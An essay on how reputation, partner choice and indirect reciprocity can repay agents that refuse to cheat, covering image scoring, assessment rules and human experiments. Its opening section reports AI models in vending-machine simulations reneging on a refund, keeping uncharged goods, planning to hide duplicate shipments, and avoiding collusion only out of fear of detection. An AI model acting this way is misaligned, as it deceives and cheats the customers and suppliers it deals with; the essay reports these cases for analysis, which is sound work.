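# Reputation, partner choice and indirect reciprocity as rewards for agents that refuse to cheat

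## What refusing to cheat costs, and what could repay it

Some agents refuse to cheat or exploit others even when they would profit and nobody would find out, so they give up gains that less scrupulous rivals take. Economists and evolutionary biologists have studied how other agents might make up for this loss. They usually point to reputation, partner choice and indirect reciprocity, in which third parties help an agent because it helped, or did not cheat, somebody else. Whether these rewards make up for the loss depends on how much agents can find out about one another, how long they keep dealing with one another, and how easily a cheat can appear honest.

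Refusing to cheat may cost no more than the price of a chocolate bar. Early in 2026, Anthropic's AI model Claude Opus 4.6 was running a simulated vending machine business when a customer asked for a refund on an out-of-date Snickers. The model agreed, but V2 Radio's *Claude Opus 4.6* reports that it then reconsidered because "every dollar matters". TechRadar's *Claude surprised researchers by running a vending machine business* adds that the customer never got the refund. The model had been told to do whatever it took to maximise its bank balance. If a customer can neither take her business elsewhere nor warn anybody, a refund only reduces that balance.

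Later models found larger savings. In Andon Labs' *Vending-Bench 2*, a model runs such a business for a simulated year and is scored on its final bank balance. Andon Labs' *Opus 5.5, GPT-6 Sol and Grok 4.7 on Vending-Bench* (2026) reports that GPT-6 Sol kept goods its suppliers had never charged it for, and that Grok 4.7 wrote in its own notes that it would hide duplicate shipments as a policy. Yet the top earner was GPT-6 Astra, which never lied. It averaged $15,515, against $14,428 for GPT-6 Sol and $10,537 for Grok 4.7. These models differ in much besides honesty, so we cannot infer from the ranking how much honesty cost or earned Astra. The ranking does show that an honest agent can win when it is good enough at the rest of the business. But a shop that keeps a surplus crate and hears no more about it still gains the value of that crate.

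### Scrupulous agents and opportunists

A *scrupulous agent* refuses to cheat or exploit even when it would gain by doing so and would escape detection. An *opportunist* behaves well only while good behaviour pays. For long stretches the two may act identically. An earlier Andon Labs post, *Opus 4.8 on Vending-Bench* (2026), contains a neat pair of examples. Claude Opus 4.8 decided against fixing prices with a rival because the scheme was "risky and probably against the rules". Claude Sonnet 4.5 also declined to collude, but its reasoning was that ethics and integrity mattered more than short-term gains. Opus 4.8 had an opportunist's reason and Sonnet 4.5 a scrupulous one, and a competitor would have seen the same thing from both, namely no cartel. (Nor does a stated reason settle what either model would do if the risk disappeared.)

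The difference matters most when agents with different values compete over a long time, and the more successful ones grow, reproduce or attract imitators. Suppose scruples reduce an agent's growth from 5% to 4% a period. After 100 periods, an unscrupulous rival that started at the same size is about 2.6 times as large, and after 500 periods about 120 times. The scrupulous agent's other values lose ground along with its scruples. If rewards from others fully offset the lost growth, this pressure disappears, and if they more than offset it, the pressure favors scrupulous agents.

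### Three games

Game theorists study the problem with a few small games. In the *prisoner's dilemma*, two players choose at the same time whether to cooperate or defect. Each cell below gives the row player's payoff first.

| | Other cooperates | Other defects |
|---|---|---|
| **Cooperate** | 3, 3 | 0, 5 |
| **Defect** | 5, 0 | 1, 1 |

Defecting earns a player more whatever the other player does, with 5 instead of 3 against a cooperator and 1 instead of 0 against a defector. But if both players reason this way, each earns 1 instead of the 3 they would have earned by both cooperating.

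Much of the theory of reputation uses a special case, the *donation game*, in which a donor may pay a cost c to give a recipient a larger benefit b. *Five Rules for the Evolution of Cooperation* (Nowak, 2006) sets out the row player's payoffs when each player can donate to the other. The numbers here use b = 3 and c = 1.

| | Other helps | Other refuses |
|---|---|---|
| **Help** | b − c = 2 | −c = −1 |
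| **Refuse** | b = 3 | 0 |

Refusing saves exactly c, whatever the other player does, so the price of good conduct is easy to read off.

The *trust game* is closer to ordinary commerce, because one side has to go first. A trustor starts with 4 and either keeps it or hands it to a trustee. Money handed over triples to 12, and the trustee then returns half or keeps it all. Payoffs are listed with the trustor's first.

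| | Trustee returns half | Trustee keeps everything |
|---|---|---|
| **Trustor hands over 4** | 6, 6 | 0, 12 |
| **Trustor keeps 4** | 4, 0 | 4, 0 |

In a *one-shot interaction*, two agents deal with each other once and never meet again. If nobody else hears about it, an opportunist in the trustee's place keeps the 12. A trustor who foresees this keeps the 4, and the trustee gets nothing. A trustee known to be an opportunist therefore loses 6 before it has any chance to cheat.

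In most of these models, cooperation means helping, which is different from refusing to cheat. In *The benefits of being seen to help others*, a review of the theory, Roberts, Raihani and colleagues (2021) treat a good reputation throughout as something an agent earns by making a sacrifice to benefit someone else. But an agent may return every surplus crate it receives and never give anything away, while another may give generously from the proceeds of fraud.

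Some of the arithmetic still applies if c is the gain that an agent forgoes by refusing to cheat and b is the loss that its would-be victim avoids. But b no longer has to exceed c. A shop that keeps $50 worth of goods it wasn't charged for gains $50 and its supplier loses $50, so returning the goods creates no surplus from which to repay the shop. The surplus has to come from elsewhere, most likely from the trade that trust makes possible, as when the trustor's 4 becomes 12.

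Restraint is also hard to see. A gift has at least one witness, the recipient, but observers can't tell someone who decided against a fraud from someone who never had the chance to commit it. Results about helpers therefore apply most safely to honest acts that others can see, such as returning a crate, paying a refund or keeping a bargain.

### Who repays, and for what

Suppose a shop sends back a crate that its supplier delivered by mistake. Under *direct reciprocity*, the supplier returns the favour, perhaps with better terms on the next order. Under *indirect reciprocity*, the favour comes from a third party that has seen or heard what the shop did. Models of indirect reciprocity usually give each agent some public mark. One example is an image score, a running count that rises when the agent helps and falls when it refuses to help.

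*Partner choice* means choosing whom to deal with and avoiding or leaving partners who cheat, so an honest shop gets the business that a dishonest one loses. *Commitment* is a disposition or device that makes an agent keep to a course it will later have reason to abandon. It can benefit the agent even in a single meeting, as long as the other side can detect it in advance. For example, a trustor who knows that the trustee cannot bring itself to keep the 12 will hand over the 4.

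Indirect reciprocity and partner choice are easy to confuse because in both an agent benefits from being seen to behave well, and Roberts and colleagues complain that the literature has confused them. One difference they identify is whether rewarding the agent requires a sacrifice. In indirect reciprocity, the observer gives something up to benefit the original helper, so a theory has to explain why the observer does this. Somebody who chooses a good partner expects to gain from the partnership, which is enough to explain the choice.

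They also separate the two by the basis of the reward, which is the helper's past actions in indirect reciprocity and the helper's inferred future value in partner choice. This is close to a distinction on which the prospects of scrupulous agents depend. A *reward for conduct* is a benefit that others give for observed acts, and an opportunist can earn it by acting the same way. A *reward for character* is a benefit that others give an agent because they believe it would not cheat even unobserved. The two distinctions do not quite match, because future value includes skill and resources as well as good intentions, and an opportunist whom everyone will be watching may have excellent future value. For example, a customer who picks the best-rated shop because a shop with that rating has too much to lose is rewarding conduct.

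The trust game shows how much good character can earn. If the two players will not meet again and no record is kept, the trustor cannot hold the trustee to past good behaviour, so the decision depends only on the probability p that this trustee will return half. Handing over the money yields 6p on average and keeping it yields 4, so the trustor should hand it over only if p is above two thirds. A trustee whom others rightly believe scrupulous earns 6, while a recognised opportunist earns nothing. Good character is therefore rewarded when others recognise it, but an opportunist who passes for scrupulous earns 12, the largest payoff in the table.

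### A break-even condition

When does restraint pay for itself? The following calculation is an illustration and leaves out a good deal. Suppose that cheating once brings a gain g. With probability q, the *observability* of conduct, those who deal with the agent next learn of it. They then treat it worse, at a cost to it of v in every later round. Each round is followed by another with probability d. The expected number of later rounds is d + d² + d³ + …, which comes to d/(1 − d), and restraint pays if

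g < q · d · v / (1 − d).

If v = 1, d = 0.9 and g = 2, the agent can expect nine more rounds, so it would lose 9 in all if exposed. When q is 0.5, the expected loss from cheating is 4.5, which is more than the gain of 2, so the agent does better not to cheat. When q is 0.1, the expected loss is 0.9, so it does better to cheat. The expected loss equals the gain at q = 2/9, or about 22%. This threshold stays the same if the temptation recurs, because an agent that cheats unnoticed faces the same choice in the next round.

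The condition agrees with a standard result in a simple case, where two players repeat the donation game, each always sees what the other did (q = 1), and one refusal to donate ends the cooperation for good. Refusing to donate gains c at once and forfeits b − c in every later round. Substituting these for g and v gives d > c/b, the usual condition for direct reciprocity to sustain cooperation. With b = 3 and c = 1, cooperation can be sustained if the chance of meeting again is more than one in three.

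The inequality does not depend on character, so an opportunist can make the same calculation and will also refrain from cheating when that earns more. At q = 0.5, the opportunist and the scrupulous agent both behave well and earn the same. At q = 0.1, the opportunist cheats and earns 2 − 0.9 = 1.1 more on each occasion. An opportunist who underestimates the chance of exposure could fall behind, but rewards for conduct can at best bring the scrupulous agent level with one who calculates correctly. To get ahead, the scrupulous agent needs rewards for character, which at q = 0.1 would have to be worth more than 1.1 for every temptation it turns down.

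Faked signals mainly lower q. A seller that buries complaints under invented praise makes the next customer less likely to learn of its cheating, and a fall in q from 0.5 to 0.1 is enough to reverse the answer above. If faking becomes common, v may fall too, because customers who no longer believe good records will pay little extra for one. With q still at 0.5, a drop in v from 1 to 0.4 reduces the expected loss to 1.8, which makes cheating profitable.

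Being able to discard its identity doesn't change a cheat's chance of exposure, q, but it limits the loss that follows. Suppose a new identity, with a record as good as the old one had before exposure, costs K. An exposed cheat facing a loss of 9 will buy one whenever K is less than 9, which caps its loss at K. If K = 3 and q = 0.5, the expected loss is 1.5, less than the gain of 2 from cheating. At that q, refusing to cheat is the better choice only if K exceeds 4, however many rounds remain.

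One-off meetings can lower d. If no further round follows, the right-hand side is zero, and any gain makes cheating the better choice. Even at d = 0.5 the agent expects only one more round, and with q = 0.5 the expected loss is 0.5. A very large g also favours cheating, because the gain from one opportunity can exceed the expected loss over all the remaining rounds. However, d includes the chance of dealing again with anyone who might hear of the cheating, not just the victim. A shop that serves each tourist only once can still lose future business if tourists tell each other how it treated them. Roberts and colleagues doubt that such information spreads much on its own, arguing that in large, fluid societies people who meet only once are unlikely to know each other's reputations.

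## How a public record of conduct rewards cooperation

In the simplest theory of indirect reciprocity, an agent's whole record is one number that everybody can read. Nowak and Sigmund (1998), in *Evolution of Indirect Reciprocity by Image Scoring / The Dynamics of Indirect Reciprocity*, used this idea to model whether helping others can benefit players who practically never meet the same partner twice.

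### The image-scoring model

All players start life with an image score of 0. In each round two of them meet at random and play the donation game, one as donor and the other as recipient. Helping raises the donor's score by one and refusing lowers it by one. The recipient's score stays the same.

A player's strategy is a whole number k, and the player helps anyone whose score is at least k. Somebody with k = 0 helps newcomers and those who have helped at least as often as they have refused. Scores run from −5 to +5, so a player with k = −5 helps everybody and a player with k = +6 helps nobody. At the end of a generation, players leave offspring in proportion to their payoffs. The offspring inherit the strategy but not the score. (Reproduction can also stand for imitation, if people copy whoever is doing well.)

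Nowak and Sigmund simulated this with 100 players, a random initial mix of strategies, b = 1 and c = 0.1. Each generation had 125 pairings, so a player took part in 2.5 of them on average. After 10 generations the strategies spreading were −1, 0, +2 and +5, a mixture of helpers and near-total refusers. After 20 generations −4, −1 and 0 dominated. By generation 150 almost everybody had k = 0, the strictest strategy that still helps a newcomer, and by generation 166 every other strategy had died out.

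Reputation can support cooperation with surprisingly little punishment. Nowak and Sigmund found that about two interactions per lifetime can be enough. A defector with two interactions suffers for refusing only if it is first a donor and then a recipient, which happens one time in four.

Cooperation does not last once mutation is added. When each offspring had a one-in-a-thousand chance of adopting a random strategy, with 300 pairings a generation, the population cycled endlessly between cooperation and defection. Once everyone helps, nobody has a low score, so players who check scores act the same as players who don't and earn the same. The share of players who help indiscriminately then drifts by chance. When it gets high enough, so many donors help without checking scores that defectors take over, until discriminating players return. In simulations without unconditional helpers, cooperation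 lasted much longer.

In a simpler version of the model, with two scores, two rounds, b = 3 and c = 1, the fate of defectors depends on how many players discriminate when the defectors appear. If more than two thirds discriminate, the defectors fail at once. If the share is between a half and two thirds, they spread for a while and then vanish, leaving more discriminators than before. Below a half, they win. Frequent attempts at defection therefore keep discriminators numerous, and cooperation is in danger after a long period without them.

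In the model described so far, every player knows every score. Nowak and Sigmund also tested a version in which about ten random onlookers watch each interaction and each player keeps a private tally, scoring strangers as 0. Cooperative strategies then made up 90% of the population over time in groups of 20, where ten onlookers are half the group, 47% in groups of 50, and 18% in groups of 100, where ten onlookers are a tenth of the group.

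### How well known a record has to be

Nowak and Sigmund reduced the score to two values to find out how observable conduct must be to sustain helping. A player is good if it helped when it was last a donor, and bad if it refused. Discriminators refuse recipients they know to be bad and help everyone else, including players whose score they don't know. The probability that a donor knows the recipient's score is q.

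The result follows from looking at one player who has a good score and is thinking of refusing, in a population of discriminators.

1. Refusing saves c.
2. The bad score lasts until the player is next a donor and can help. In any round it is equally likely to be donor or recipient, so on average it will be a recipient once before then.
3. On that occasion the donor knows of the refusal with probability q and withholds b. The expected loss is qb.

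Helping therefore pays if qb > c, or

q > c/b.

This assumes a long game. If another round follows only with probability d, the player can expect to be a recipient d/(2 − d) times, instead of once, before its next turn as a donor. Helping is then worthwhile only if the average number of rounds, 1/(1 − d), exceeds (bq + c)/(bq − c). The table gives the results for b = 3 and c = 1, where q must exceed one third.

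| Observability q | Expected loss from refusing, in a long game | Average number of rounds must exceed |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3 | 2 |
| 0.5 | 1.5 | 5 |
| 0.4 | 1.2 | 11 |
| 0.3 | 0.9 | no number is enough |

Cooperation was much easier to sustain in Nowak and Sigmund's simulation than in this case. The benefit of helping was ten times the cost and every player knew everyone's score, so 1.2 rounds would be enough to sustain it.

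Donors also have to act on what they know. If only a share x of them discriminates, the expected loss from refusing to help falls to xqb. At q = 0.5 in the example, refusing is the better choice unless more than two thirds of donors discriminate. Even a widely known record gives people little reason to cooperate if donors help everybody regardless of their record.

The condition closely resembles the break-even condition in the previous section, except that one helpful act now restores the player's good reputation, whereas the earlier penalty lasted for the rest of the game. The penalty for a single refusal is therefore smaller, and a long future cannot make up for poor observability.

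The model's defectors do not cheat in the ordinary sense. They only keep their own money, so an honest miser would score as badly as they do. To apply the model to cheating, suppose again that c is the cheat's gain and b is the victim's loss, and that agents repay honesty only by not cheating honest agents. For the shop with the surplus crate, c and b are equal, so q would have to exceed 1, which is impossible. If a fraud brings the cheat $10 and costs the victim $50, a q above 0.2 is enough. A record used in this way can deter cheating in which the victim loses more than the cheat gains, but not theft in which the two amounts are equal, unless honest agents also gain something more, such as trade. Scrupulous agents would also enforce such a system poorly, because they would not cheat even a known cheat and would have to withhold favours or custom instead.

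### Who would refuse a cheat?

The three steps above apply to any refusal, so a player also loses by refusing to help somebody with a bad score. In the example with q = 0.5, a player who turns away a known defector saves 1 but loses an expected 1.5. The condition that makes helping worthwhile also makes it a mistake to refuse anybody, yet the system works only if enough players refuse defectors.

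Nowak and Sigmund themselves pointed out that discriminators are worse off for doing work that benefits everyone. In their version of the model with full information and a random number of rounds, discriminators receive a lower payoff than unconditional helpers whenever helping is advantageous at all and any defectors are present.

Leimar and Hammerstein (2001) turned this into the best-known criticism of image scoring. Engelmann and Fischbacher (2009) explain in *Indirect reciprocity and strategic reputation building in an experimental helping game* that the original simulation included too few kinds of strategy. Leimar and Hammerstein added players who look only at their own score. Such a player helps anyone who asks when it needs to improve its record, and stops when its record is good enough. These players can invade a population of discriminators and take over.

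Cooperation should not last long after the takeover, because nobody is left to reward a good score. Nowak and Sigmund's simulations support this. When donors could consider both their own score and the recipient's, between 55% and 80% of interactions were cooperative, depending on the set-up. When donors considered only their own score, fewer than 0.1% were.

Panchanathan and Boyd (2003), in *A tale of two defectors*, found that image scoring cannot support indirect reciprocity once the model includes errors, but a rule that excuses justified refusals to help can.

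In *Evolution of Indirect Reciprocity*, Nowak and Sigmund (2005) answered the critics partly by likening discrimination to costly punishment, which people carry out in many other experiments. This makes it plausible that people discriminate, but it doesn't explain how discriminators avoid being outcompeted by players who leave discrimination to others. Nowak and Sigmund also objected to models that divide the population into many small groups with some movement between them, such as Leimar and Hammerstein's. In such a population, groups of cooperators can outgrow groups of defectors, and in extreme cases cooperation evolves without reputations. A result from such a model may therefore reflect competition between groups as much as indirect reciprocity.

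In some models of indirect reciprocity, missing information can protect cooperation. A discriminator who refuses to help a bad player becomes bad, the next discriminator who refuses to help that one becomes bad too, and so the bad score spreads. The chain ends when the latest bad player meets someone who helps anyway, either an unconditional helper or a discriminator who does not know the player's score. Under some assumptions about the number of rounds, or if players come to know more people as they age, the population can settle into a stable mix of discriminating and unconditional helpers that defectors cannot invade. Occasional involuntary refusals can even add to the stability. These results are hard to reconcile with Panchanathan and Boyd's unqualified conclusion unless the stability of cooperation depends on details such as how long the game lasts and who knows what. In the versions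 with an uncertain number of rounds, a population that starts with too few discriminators still ends up with only defectors.

Random pairing may partly explain the cycles of cooperation and defection. Roberts (2015), in *Partner Choice Drives the Evolution of Cooperation via Indirect Reciprocity*, found these cycles when pairs formed at random, but almost full cooperation when donors could choose whom in their group to help.

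### Do people reward a good record?

People help those who have helped others. Wedekind and Milinski (2000), in *Cooperation through image scoring in humans*, showed this with Swiss students who could give each other small sums under pseudonyms. *Reputation, a universal currency for human social interactions* (Milinski, 2016) describes eight groups of ten. (The Chronicle of Philanthropy's *'Science': An Evolutionary Explanation of Giving* (2000) puts the total at 79, so one group was presumably a player short.) In each of six rounds, every student acted once as donor and once as recipient. A gift cost the donor 2 francs and brought the recipient 4. Donors saw all of the recipient's earlier decisions, and the experimenters had told them that the recipient could never repay them.

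In seven of the eight groups, recipients who got money had a higher average score than those who got none. Students who seldom gave tended to save their gifts for people with very high scores. Russell, Stoilova and Dosoftei (2020), in *Cooperation through image scoring*, repeated the experiment with six groups of ten and got the same main result. Theirs is the only replication listed in FORRT's *Cooperation Through Image Scoring in Humans*, an entry in an online atlas of replications.

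More information about a recipient seems to increase cooperation. Nowak and Sigmund's 2005 review describes an experiment in which donors cooperated more the more they knew. Some knew nothing about the recipient, others knew the recipient's last decision, and a third group also knew the score of the person affected by that decision.

These results don't show why donors give, because in Wedekind and Milinski's experiment a donor's own decision also went on public record. A student who gave to a generous recipient may have wanted to reward generosity, or may only have wanted to improve their own record. Seinen and Schram (2006) faced the same difficulty in a longer helping game, where every player had a public score based on recent decisions, except in a control condition without reputations. Engelmann and Fischbacher report that many of Seinen and Schram's donors responded to the recipient's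 score, but a substantial share also responded to their own.

Engelmann and Fischbacher separated the two motives by hiding half of the scores. Eighty students in Zurich played in five sessions of 16. In each of 80 periods, the computer randomly paired donors with recipients, and each donor could spend 6 points to give the recipient 15. Each student had a public score for one half of the session and a private score for the other half. A score showed the student's last five decisions as a donor, and donors saw it only if it was public. A donor whose own score was private had nothing to gain from a good record, but could still see the record of a recipient with a public score. The table shows how often donors helped.

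| | Recipient's score public | Recipient's score private |
|---|---|---|
| **Donor's score public** | 74% | 69% |
| **Donor's score private** | 37% | 32% |

Some helping was clearly not strategic, since donors with private scores still helped about a third of the time. They helped more when the recipient had a better record, a pattern that appeared in all five sessions. But giving donors a public score roughly doubled the rate of helping, a much larger effect than any associated with the recipient.

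A good public record raised a student's expected earnings, up to a point. Counting both the points lost by helping and the points gained from being helped, the expected earnings per period were 2.42 points for students who kept a public score of four out of five, 1.92 for those with a five, and nothing for those with a zero. Four was the most profitable score in every session. It was also the most common public score, whereas the most common private score was zero. Students helped more when their public score fell below four and less when it rose above four, as Leimar and Hammerstein's invaders would.

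For an agent that keeps to its principles every time, this is a discouraging result, because its perfect score would have brought in about a fifth less than a record with one well-judged lapse. (The lapse in question is a refusal to give, of course, and people may be less forgiving of one fraud in five.)

### Who came out ahead

Engelmann and Fischbacher also compared each person's behaviour with and without a public score. Twenty of the 80 students never helped while their score was private but helped several times when it was public, so their giving was purely opportunistic. Twelve of these 20 also paid no clear attention to whether the recipient deserved help, so they did nothing to sustain the system of rewards.

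Students who responded strongly to having a public score but not to the recipient's record earned 1.23 times their session's average. Those who rewarded good records but responded weakly or not at all to having a public score earned 0.69 times the average. Engelmann and Fischbacher conclude that, if payoffs decided who reproduced, the first type would quickly drive out the others and eventually undermine cooperation.

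We should expect roughly this result if a public record rewards conduct but not character. Students gave up 6 points each time they helped in private, and by design nobody could learn of it, so those who helped anyway could not earn a reward for character. The comparison doesn't isolate how much students lost by being principled, because the low earners also gave up points to reward others. But it does show that a system can reward people well for helping in public while the most consistent helpers still earn less than others.

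Other experiments have had mixed results on whether generous players end up better off. Nowak and Sigmund report in their review that in the series with three levels of information, people who gave more also received more but ended up slightly poorer. In another experiment, the frequent givers finished with the highest payoffs. Nowak and Sigmund suggest that the results may differ because the second experiment had more rounds, or because its players saw a recipient's whole history instead of just the last decision. The givers' advantage appeared only after about a dozen rounds. Both explanations fit the theory, in which the reward for helping grows with the length of the game and the quality of the record.

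In laboratory experiments too, people who refuse to help a cheat can lose help from others. Milinski, Semmann and colleagues (2001), in *Cooperation through indirect reciprocity*, tested whether people blame those who refuse help to the undeserving. According to Milinski's later account, each group had six ordinary players and one whom the experimenters had secretly told to refuse every time. Over 16 rounds, people who refused this player were then refused help themselves, almost as often as if observers simply counted refusals and much more often than if observers had excused them. The refusers also gave more to everybody else, apparently to repair their records. Many people therefore refused this player even though they seem to have expected to lose help for it.

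### Shared funds and a blackout programme

A good record earned in one game can also bring people rewards in another. In a *public goods game*, each member of a group can pay into a common fund, which the experimenter multiplies and divides equally among all members, including those who paid nothing. In Milinski's example, four people can each pay in €1, and the fund is then doubled. If all four pay, each gains €1. If only three pay, each of them gains €0.50 and the fourth gains €1.50. Contributions usually start fairly high and fall within a few rounds.

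Milinski, Semmann and Krambeck (2002) found that contributions in a public goods game stayed high when its rounds alternated with rounds in which players could give money to one another. The players, in groups of six, kept the same pseudonyms throughout, and those who had just failed to contribute to the fund received fewer gifts. In other groups, eight rounds of the public goods game came first and eight rounds of giving followed. After round 16, every group played four more public goods rounds. Only some of the players knew that no more rounds of giving would come, and their contributions collapsed.

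Withholding a gift from a free-rider punishes them and saves the donor money. Under ordinary image scoring it also harms the donor's reputation, but Nowak and Sigmund argue that it need not do so if observers judge people by what they paid into the fund.

Milinski reports that in a later experiment, Semmann and colleagues gave each player two names instead of one, only one of which would carry over into the giving game. Twenty groups of six played the public goods game under both names, ten using the transferable name first and ten using it second. In both orders, the same players contributed much more under the transferable name, when their partners in the giving game could find out what they had done.

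Making conduct public has also increased cooperation outside the laboratory. In *Powering up with indirect reciprocity in a large-scale field experiment*, Yoeli, Hoffman and colleagues (2013) worked with a Californian electricity company to recruit customers to a blackout-prevention programme. Members let the company turn down their air conditioners when demand was dangerously high. Some of the 2,413 people in the study could join by writing their name and home number on a sheet in a shared area of their housing complex, where neighbours would see it, while others wrote only a code that did not identify them. Sign-ups were about three times as high with names, and the effect was more than four times that of the company's earlier $25 payment. This is good evidence that people in ordinary life will give something up for a better record, but the sign-up figures don't show whether their neighbours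 ever did anything for them in return.

Nearly all of these findings are about giving. The students in Zurich and the customers in California could refuse without cheating anybody. Free-riding in the public goods game is a little closer to cheating, since the free-rider takes a share of what others paid in, but the rules allow it and nobody has promised to contribute. The trust game is a better test of honesty, because the trustee can betray the person who went first. Milinski mentions an experiment in which trustors relied heavily on gossip about how the trustee had treated other people in earlier rounds of helping, so they took a reputation for helping as a sign that somebody could be trusted with money. That inference may often be sound, but a trustor in Zurich who went by public scores would have struggled to identify the 20 students who never helped when their scores were hidden.

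## How observers judge a refusal, and what happens when they disagree

Under image scoring, players lose a point for refusing to help a cheat, so the obvious fix is to excuse a refusal when the recipient deserved it. Sigmund (2015) points out in *The basis of morality* that refusing to help a bad player should clearly count as good, but it is less clear how observers should judge somebody who helps one. The answer matters a good deal for the reputation of an agent that treats everybody well, including known cheats.

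### What a rule can take into account

An *assessment rule* turns an act and its context into a good or bad reputation. Under a first-order rule, observers look only at what the donor did. Under a second-order rule, they also consider the recipient's reputation, and under a third-order rule, the donor's previous reputation as well. If a reputation can only be good or bad, there are 4 possible first-order rules, 16 second-order rules and 256 third-order rules.

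The table gives the donor's new reputation under four well-known rules.

| What the donor did | Image scoring | Simple standing | Stern judging | Shunning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Helped a good recipient | good | good | good | good |
| Refused a good recipient | bad | bad | bad | bad |
| Helped a bad recipient | good | good | bad | bad |
| Refused a bad recipient | bad | good | good | bad |

The rules differ only in how observers should judge a donor who meets a bad recipient. Under simple standing, the most lenient rule, they judge the donor good whether the donor helps or refuses. It belongs to a family of rules based on *standing*, the idea that people lose their good name only by refusing to help somebody who has one. Under stern judging, observers judge the donor good for refusing, while helping is as damaging to the donor's reputation as refusing a good recipient. Under shunning, observers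 judge the donor bad either way.

### The leading eight

Ohtsuki and Iwasa (2004) searched all 256 assessment rules, each combined with the 16 possible ways of deciding whom to help. They were looking for combinations that keep cooperation going and that players with other habits cannot invade. Eight passed, and theorists call them the "leading eight". According to Glynatsi, Hilbe and Murase (2025), in *Exact conditions for evolutionary stability in indirect reciprocity under noise*, they share four principles:

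- Good donors help good recipients and stay good.
- Anybody who refuses a good recipient becomes bad.
- Good donors may refuse bad recipients and stay good.
- Bad donors become good again by helping a good recipient.

Simple standing and stern judging are among the leading eight norms, but image scoring and shunning are not, because those two don't excuse a good donor who refuses to help a bad recipient. The eight differ in how they judge three cases: a good donor who helps a bad recipient, a bad donor who helps one, and a bad donor who refuses to help one. Each case can be judged good or bad, which gives 2 × 2 × 2 = 8 combinations.

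Ohtsuki and Iwasa assumed *public assessment*, in which everybody agrees about who is good. Glynatsi and colleagues keep that assumption but allow errors of any size, and work out exactly when a rule is *evolutionarily stable*, meaning that a few newcomers who act differently earn less than the players already there. Suppose that a share m of judgements come out reversed, that an intended act of help fails with probability s, and that a refusal passes for help with probability h. Simple standing and stern judging are then stable if

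b/c > 1 / [(1 − 2m)(1 − s)(1 − h)].

If all three errors occur 10% of the time, the benefit of help must be at least 1.54 times its cost. If half of all refusals are mistaken for help and the other two errors stay at 10%, the minimum rises to 2.78 times. Surprisingly, stern judging tolerates no more error than simple standing, although earlier simulations had made it look like the best of the eight. Glynatsi and colleagues suggest that stern judging did well in those simulations because players lose more by departing from it.

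Cooperation may suffer less when observers miss some of a donor's acts than when donors sometimes cannot see a recipient's reputation. Kim and Murase (2025) compared the two cases in *Incomplete Reputation Information and Punishment in Indirect Reciprocity*, again with public assessment. In the first, a donor's old reputation stands until observers see another act. If they see one act in four, a reputation lasts four times as long, so each observed act matters four times as much and the incentive to help is unchanged. In the second, a recipient's reputation is sometimes unavailable when the donor has to decide. Cooperation then becomes harder to sustain, and the payoffs again give Nowak and Sigmund's condition, q > c/b.

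### The agent that helps everybody

An *unconditional cooperator* helps every recipient, including known cheats. Under image scoring and simple standing it stays in good standing. Under stern judging and shunning it becomes bad each time it helps a bad recipient, and good again when it next helps a good one. If a good donor helps a bad recipient, four of the leading eight rules leave its reputation good and the other four make it bad.

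An agent's earnings depend on its standing and also on the money it spends helping cheats. The next table gives an example with b = 3 and c = 1. Everybody else follows the rule in the first column, helping good recipients and refusing bad ones. All observers agree, but one judgement in ten is reversed. Earnings are for one turn as donor and one as recipient.

| Rule | Followers earn | Unconditional cooperator is good | Unconditional cooperator earns | Unconditional defector earns |
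|---|---|---|---|---|
| Image scoring | 1.00 | 90% of the time | 1.70 | 0.30 |
| Simple standing | 1.80 | 90% of the time | 1.70 | 0.54 |
| Stern judging | 1.80 | 82% of the time | 1.46 | 0.54 |
| Shunning | 1.00 | 50% of the time | 0.50 | 0.30 |

Under image scoring, the unconditional cooperator does far better than the followers, who have a good reputation only half the time, and this weakness eventually lets defectors invade. Under simple standing, the unconditional cooperator has as good a reputation as anyone and loses only the 0.10 it gives to bad recipients. Under stern judging, it loses the same 0.10 and another 0.24 in help from others.

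An unconditional cooperator cannot earn more than the agents that follow a stable rule. If it did, it would spread among them, and the rule would not be stable. So a society that can keep defectors out for good has to leave the agent that helps everybody at least slightly worse off than those that discriminate.

A scrupulous agent can refuse to cheat people without having to help them. It can turn away a known cheat, which preserves a good donor's reputation under all of the leading eight, and earn the full 1.80. It has difficulty only when withholding something would be dishonest. Suppose a supplier notorious for swindling its customers delivers a surplus crate by mistake, and an honest shop sends it back. Observers who follow simple standing have no objection, but strict followers of stern judging might see the return as a favour to a swindler and think worse of the shop. Most people would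 surely distinguish paying a debt from doing a favour, but a rule with only two acts, helping and refusing, cannot express that distinction.

The difficulty is greater if observers expect people to harm cheats. Glynatsi and colleagues add a third act, punishment, in which the donor gives up some of its own payoff to reduce the recipient's. Under some of the resulting stable rules, a good donor has to punish a bad recipient, and one who only withholds help gets a bad reputation. These rules can sustain cooperation when the benefit of helping is too small for the leading eight to do so, because a bad reputation now leads to losses as well as missed help. A scrupulous agent could perhaps help pay for fining a cheat without violating its principles. But if the customary punishment for a swindler were to swindle him back, the agent would have to refuse and accept a bad reputation.

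### Which rule do people use?

The evidence doesn't establish that observers use any one rule. In the experiment by Milinski and colleagues, people received less help after refusing a player who never gave, which suggests image scoring rather than standing. Sigmund, citing that experiment, doubts that people normally have enough information to do better than image scoring. To know whether Ann was right to refuse Ben, an observer has to know Ben's reputation, which may depend on whom Ben had refused, and so on.

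Other experiments have found more variety. *Indirect reciprocity with private, noisy, and incomplete information* (Hilbe, Schmid and colleagues, 2018) cites work by Swakman and colleagues (2016) in which some people behaved like unconditional defectors, some behaved like unconditional cooperators, and others used more sophisticated rules that took context into account. Glynatsi and colleagues judge that people's behaviour broadly fits the four principles of the leading eight, but that the evidence is mixed on whether people excuse a justified refusal. A scrupulous agent needs that principle most, because refusing to deal with cheats is its main way of acting against them, so it would be wise to let others know why it refused.

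### How one mistake spreads

Under *private assessment*, each observer keeps their own opinion of everybody else. These opinions can differ because observers may miss different events or misread the same one. *Evolutionary stability of cooperation in indirect reciprocity under noisy and private assessment* (Fujimoto and Ohtsuki, 2023) illustrates the danger of such disagreement with three people, here called Ann, Ben and Carl, who start out thinking well of each other.

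1. Ben helps Ann, but Carl misreads what happened and decides that Ben is bad.
2. Carl later refuses to help Ben, and believes that he is right to do so.
3. Ann and Ben still think that Ben is good, so both now consider Carl bad.

The assessment rule determines how much further the disagreement spreads. Suppose Ann now helps Ben. Under simple standing, Carl approves of Ann even though he thinks Ben is bad, so Ann's reputation is not in dispute. Under stern judging, Carl decides Ann is bad because she helped a bad person, while Ben thinks she is good.

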